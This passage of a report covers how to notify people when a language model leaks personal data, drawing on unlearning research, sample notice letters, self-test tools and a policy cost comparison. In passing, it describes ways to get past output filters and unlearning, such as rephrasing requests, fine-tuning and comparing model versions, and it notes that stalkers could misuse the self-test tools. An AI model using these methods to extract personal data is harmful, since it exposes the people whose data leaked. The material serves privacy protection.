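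In the government's defense, it feared in 2023 that publicity could get people killed, and by May 2025 it had moved 16,156 people affected by the breach to Britain. A developer that used the same reasoning to keep quiet about leaked phone numbers would be comparing its situation with one in which publicity might have killed people, and it would need to show what it was doing for the people it hadn't told.

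Most of the harms described here are poor arguments for silence, because the company can reduce them by changing how it tells people. It can avoid much of the distress by giving a clear explanation and someone to call, and much of the revelation by using a plain envelope or a phone call. Exposure is a better reason to delay, but mainly to delay telling the public. A company that does so could tell its regulator at once, name the repair it is waiting for and set a date for reviewing the decision. The Afghan order stayed in force after its justification had gone, even though a judge was overseeing it, so whoever reviews the delay also needs fresh evidence about the risk, preferably from someone other than the organization that caused the leak.

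## What a notice should say, and the alternatives to a letter

A person who learns that a model has leaked their data will probably want to know whether it can happen again, which depends on what the developer or deployer has done to prevent it. Some remedies only hide the data, and most don't affect copies of the model that other people have already downloaded. A notice that overstates the fix could leave its reader less careful than before.

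### What the sender can fix

The fastest remedy is usually an output filter, a program that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks certain text. In case A, where a chatbot gives a stranger a woman's mobile number, the filter could search every answer for her ten digits. That would catch the number as people normally write it, but a user might still get it by asking for the digits as words or in reverse order. Blocking every answer that contains her name would be harder to get around, but it would also block answers that name other people who share it.

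A list of blocked numbers protects only the people the developer knows about. To protect others, the developer can use a language model to look for personal data in the answers. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) shows that such detectors can fail at even the most basic recognition task when names are ambiguous. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes computing a risk score from the model's internal activity, so that the system can decline to answer sensitive questions. Filters like these don't cover downloaded copies of an open model.

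The woman may be able to delete the source page herself if the forum still lets her edit her old post. This keeps the number out of future crawls of the site, and out of live web searches once search engines update their copies. It doesn't change a model that has already memorized the number or the datasets that already contain the page.

The developer can also remove her number from its training data before it trains the next model. An ordinary text search can find one known number, but the developer must find every duplicate. Removal protects her only from that developer's future models, and another company may train on the same page.

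Retraining the current model without the record is the most reliable remedy. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call it the most straightforward solution but rule it out for large models because of the cost. Cost is a much weaker objection in case B, where a hospital's model shows part of a patient's notes to an employee who isn't involved in her care. The hospital fine-tuned an existing model that had not been trained on her notes, so it can delete the fine-tuned version and any backups, then repeat only the fine-tuning without her notes.

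### Whether a model can forget

Machine unlearning changes a trained model's parameters so that the model stops producing particular information. It is meant to be a substitute for retraining that takes less computation. One common method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make the chosen text less probable.

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on a small Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the Enron emails. They asked the model for people's details directly, then with a few worked examples in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning it on 50 examples. The table shows how often the model answered correctly about the records that each method was supposed to remove.

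| Model | Direct question | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| DPO, which trains the model to give a different answer | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| RMU, which alters the model's internal representations | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Comparison model, not fine-tuned on the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |

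The comparison model's 13.1 percent is a rough baseline, because some of those answers may be guesses based on people's names and the original Llama model may already have been trained on some of the emails. Gradient ascent left the fine-tuned model about 41 percentage points above that baseline, so most of the data was still recoverable. RMU brought the model much closer to the baseline, but its score on questions about unrelated news articles fell from 27 to 8. Another method instead raised the success rate of direct questions to 41 percent.

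After Chen and colleagues unlearned 5 percent of the records, direct questions recovered less than 1 percent of the other records too. The model may have learned to avoid that kind of question without losing the underlying data.

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether unlearning reaches the parameters that hold the data. They trained models on the details of invented people and let those details change only certain parameters, so they knew where the data was. They then scored how well each unlearning method targeted those parameters, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in their smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A comparison method that was given the data's location scored 0.915 and leaked the fewest addresses after further training. But for phone and driver's license numbers, the best existing method withstood further training as well as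 the comparison method did.

Changing the question can also bring back data that seemed to be gone. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that whether unlearning seemed to have worked could depend on the language of the question, although the test covered mainly one method and invented facts. Nolte and colleagues edited an older model to change who it named as US president. It gave the new name when asked directly, but still gave the old one when asked a related question. In *ShadowBench* (2026), unlearning weakened one model's answers to questions that named a person or thing, but much of the linked knowledge remained. A second model lost more of that knowledge, but its accuracy on control questions fell from 100 percent to about half or less.

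Several methods did well on direct questions, the test that matters most for ordinary users of a company's chatbot. But Chen and colleagues point out that attackers can also use the fine-tuning services that some companies sell with their closed models. A developer that has used unlearning can therefore tell the woman how many tests it ran and that her number no longer appeared in them, but it shouldn't tell her that it has erased the number.

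Unlearning can't change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and releasing a corrected version may create a new risk. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting by comparing the probability that the old and new models assign to a piece of personal data:

Forgetting score = log P(old model) − log P(new model)

If unlearning reduces the probability of the woman's number from 60 percent to one in ten billion, the score is about 22.5, using natural logarithms. Someone with both versions of the model could calculate this score for a list of possible numbers and look for an unusually high one. Unlearning's effect on other people's records would make her number harder to pick out, but a developer should test whether this method reveals it before publishing a corrected model.

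### What the notice should contain

The notice should identify the data precisely enough for the reader to judge the danger. "Your mobile number ending in 42" is more useful than "contact information". For a diagnosis, it is safer to name the type of record and offer to show the person the exact text. The notice should also name the source, because the woman in case A can delete a forum post only if she knows which one.

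A notice should explain how the sender confirmed the leak. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an audit record include the prompts, the model version, the times and the number of queries. A letter needs only a one-sentence summary of this, and the sender should keep the full record in case the person wants to complain or correct a mistake. Printing a successful prompt in the letter would show anyone who opened it how to repeat the leak.

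The sender should also tell the reader who has seen the data and which period its logs cover. It should explain whether it has filtered, unlearned or retrained the model, and whether other copies exist. Any advice should suit the data that leaked, so a letter about clinic notes shouldn't recommend credit monitoring. The sender should also state what it still doesn't know. The letter must be in plain language, since many breach letters are hard to read.

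In case B, the hospital could write something like this, with the details invented:

> Dear Ms. Hall,
>
> On March 3, a computer program at our hospital showed part of your clinic notes to an employee who was not involved in your care. We are sorry.
>
> The employee saw your name and four sentences about your visit in May 2024. We have not repeated the sentences here in case someone else opens this letter. If you would like to know what they said, we can read or show them to you in person.
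>
> We had trained the program on clinic notes, including yours, to help staff write letters. We compared its text with your record and found that it had memorized part of your notes.
>
> The employee reported this the same day and says they did not copy or share the text, but we cannot be certain that they told no one. We have checked everything the program has written since we started using it on January 12 and found no other text from your notes.
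>
> We have switched the program off and deleted every copy of it. We will not use your notes to train its replacement.
>
> You do not need to do anything. If you tell us you are worried about a particular person who works here, we will check whether they have opened your record.
>
> You can reach our privacy officer by calling the main hospital number on your appointment card and asking for the privacy office.

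Referring the patient to the phone number on her appointment card, instead of printing one in the letter, helps her tell the letter from a fake. The hospital can claim to have deleted every copy only because it controls them all. If the model in case A were open, its developer would have to write something like "We have blocked your number in our chatbot, but we cannot change copies of the model that other people have downloaded."

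### Announcing a leak to the public

When a company can't find the people affected, the law may let it make a public announcement instead. An announcement can reach regulators, journalists and businesses that use the same model. People who aren't the company's customers may also see it, but they can't learn from it whether their own details leaked.

Specific details can make an announcement more useful. If the company names the forum and the years of the posts, the woman in case A might recognize herself, but strangers would also learn where to look. The company should therefore ask the forum to hide the phone numbers before publishing the announcement. For health records, even naming the clinic may reveal too much about a small group of patients.

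### Why a model is harder to search than a breach database

A look-up service lets people check for themselves whether their information has leaked. The best known is Have I Been Pwned, a free website that the security researcher Troy Hunt launched in 2013. Visitors enter an email address and see which known breaches included it, but the site doesn't display the leaked records. If appearing in a breach is itself sensitive, as with a dating site for married people, the site shows the result only to someone who can receive email at that address.

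The site also lets people check a password without revealing it. Software on the visitor's device turns the password into a string of 40 characters, called a hash, and sends only the first five. The site returns the rest of every hash in its collection that starts with those five, and the device looks for a match. Each character has 16 possible values, so five characters allow about a million combinations. With a billion passwords in the collection, each reply would contain about 950 entries, and the site's operators couldn't tell which of them, if any, was the visitor's.

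This works because the site has a list to search, which a model lacks. VISCHER's *The right of access to large language models* (2024), an analysis by a Swiss law firm, compares a model to a digital photograph of a page of text, where nobody can find the letters by inspecting individual pixels.

Each search of a model is therefore a series of tests. To be 95 percent sure of seeing a number that appears in one answer in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 queries. If five million people each wanted that assurance, the service would have to run about 15 billion queries. The results would apply only to the version of the model and the prompts that the service had tested.

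A developer could more easily offer a search of the leaks it has already confirmed. This would be fast and cheap, but finding no match would mean only that nobody had found a leak yet. A search of the scraped web pages, like the list the EDPB recommends, would reach more people but couldn't show what the model had memorized.

### Testing a model for your own data

*ProPILE*, presented in 2023, was an early proposal for letting people run such tests themselves. A person enters several of their own details, such as a name and email address, and the tool uses them to prompt the model for another, such as a phone number. The person then checks whether the output is correct. The paper demonstrates the tool on OPT-1.3B, a small open model trained on the Pile.

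*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents LMP2, a tool that tests what commercial models associate with a person's name. Users enter their full name and choose from 50 kinds of information, such as eye color, employer or phone number. They also enter the correct answer, but the tool sends the model only its first two characters. For example, the model might have to complete the last word of "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". The tool repeats this with five wordings and 20 random beginnings, making at least 105 queries per item, and reports which answers come up most consistently.

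The researchers first tried the method on eight models, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented people. The models' answers were generally more consistent for the famous people. But most models also gave some confident answers about the invented people, and several repeatedly offered "+1", the dialing code for the US and Canada, as a phone number. Someone using such a tool could easily mistake this consistency for evidence that the model had memorized something.

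The researchers then had 303 people from 19 EU countries test GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The participants judged 45 percent of its top answers correct. For 11 of the 50 kinds of information, it was right at least 60 percent of the time.

| Information | Participants who checked it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
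| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

The 11 successes are weak evidence of memorization. A name often reveals someone's sex and suggests their native language. GPT-4o was also right for seven of the eight participants who asked how many people they had killed, but zero is a safe guess.

Staufer and Morehouse argue that guessing the most common answer can't fully explain the results, because the model also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the two-character hint could explain that success, since few eye colors start with "bl" and a model that knew nothing about the person could still complete the word. The tool tries to correct for general tendencies by comparing the answers with those for "this person", but running the same test without the real first letters would be a better way to check whether the hint explains the results.

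The zero result for phone numbers is no more conclusive, since only four people checked theirs. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions caused the most concern. Yet fewer than 3 percent of the tool's users chose to check phone numbers, and fewer than 3 percent chose medical conditions. Users may have been reluctant to type such details into the tool. A self-test can therefore miss the data people worry about most, and it sends the user's name to the company whose model they are testing.

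Most participants were not upset by what they saw. They considered only 4 percent of the outputs privacy violations, but 72 percent of participants wanted models to erase or correct personal data about them. Staufer and colleagues conclude that outputs alone can show what a model associates with a name, but not where the information came from. A self-test is therefore a reasonable basis for asking the developer to investigate, but not proof of a leak.

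### Asking the company instead

Under the GDPR, people can ask a controller for the personal data it processes about them. Nolte and colleagues argue that this right extends to data inside a model. Hamburg's data protection authority disagrees, because it believes models contain no personal data. VISCHER argues that models can contain personal data about a relatively small number of people, and that a company should answer requests by using the model as it normally does.

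VISCHER describes four ways to do this. The company can ask the model standard questions about the person, search its logs for their details, run prompts that the person supplies, or explain what it used as training data. VISCHER considers the log search closest to the purpose of the law, because it shows which data the company has actually processed. For the woman in case A, that search could reveal whether the chatbot had given her number to anyone. Asking the model standard questions might produce nothing or a made-up biography.

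VISCHER's approach could lead to a wrong answer for the patient in case B. VISCHER says that a company that uses a model only to translate or summarize text can normally answer that the model contains no relevant personal data, since any names in the output came from the input. The hospital's model helps staff draft letters, so the hospital might have given the patient that answer in good faith before the leak. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on personal records should not give that answer unless it has tested the model.

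Staufer and Morehouse suggest that people should have a right to access data that they provided or that a company collected about them, but not details that a model inferred or guessed. Companies would then not have to search for everything a model might make up about a person. But an output doesn't show where its details came from, so a company would have to check its training data and logs before refusing a request.

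### Using these tools to look up someone else

A woman can use ProPILE's method to test whether a chatbot will reveal her address by entering her name and email address, but a former partner who is trying to find her can enter the same details. LMP2 makes users agree not to look up other people, but this won't stop anyone determined to do it. A fraudster could also send a company an access request in the woman's name and receive everything in its logs about her.

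A look-up service reduces this danger if it only confirms details the user already has, but a stalker with three possible addresses could still try each one and see which the service confirmed.

Checking identities costs money and excludes some of the people the service is for. Suppose 100,000 people use a look-up service and 1 percent of them are impostors. Each identity check costs $2, and the checks stop 90 percent of impostors but wrongly reject 5 percent of genuine users. The checks would cost $200,000 and stop 900 impostors, but they would miss 100 others and turn away 4,950 genuine users. The company would also have to collect identity documents from people it previously knew very little about.

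For phone numbers and email addresses, the service can instead send the result to the number or address the user enters. A stranger who types in the woman's number learns nothing, while she gets an unexpected message that may alert her. This fails if a controlling partner reads her messages or the phone company has reassigned her number. It also doesn't work for a diagnosis, which gives the service nowhere to send the result. A home address would need a letter with a code, which is slower, and anyone else in the household could open it.

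### Four policies compared

We can compare the policies using the same invented model, whose training data contains 500 million people's contact details. The model could reproduce the details of about 833,000 of them, and the developer has confirmed that 1,000 people's details reached outsiders. Suppose 50 of those cases look severe.

Suppose also that the developer matches 70 percent of records to the right person, that checking and matching a confirmed leak costs $50, and that a letter costs $2. One percent of the people in the data use the look-up service, which searches only confirmed leaks and texts each result for five cents.

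| Policy | People with confirmed leaks who get a message | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify everyone in the data | 700, but only with a general warning | 150 million letters to the wrong person | $1 billion |
| Notify all confirmed leaks | 700 | 300 letters to the wrong person | $52,000 |
| Notify severe cases and report the rest to a regulator | 35 | 15 letters to the wrong person | $50,100 |
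| Publish a look-up service | 10 | 8,320 people told that nothing was found, though the model could reproduce their details | $250,000 |

Writing to everyone costs $1 billion. Its only advantage over writing just to the people with confirmed leaks is that it also warns many of the 832,000 people whose details the model could reproduce but is not known to have revealed.

Notifying only the severe cases saves just $1,900, because the developer has to investigate all 1,000 leaks before it can sort them. A better reason for this policy is to spare 950 people a letter they may not need. But the developer may misjudge a case because it doesn't know who is in hiding, so the report to the regulator is essential.

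The look-up service does worst on these figures because few people would think to use it. If more people did, it would reach more of those affected, but it would also falsely reassure more people unless it explained clearly what a negative result meant. Checking everyone's identity at $2 each would add $10 million to the cost.

The service could still work well alongside letters to everyone with a confirmed leak. The 300 people whose letters didn't reach them could find out by checking, and the developer wouldn't have to search for them. When someone's number isn't on the list, the service could also offer to test the model for it. If the woman in case A accepted, the developer would have her number, her permission to look for it and a way to tell her the result.
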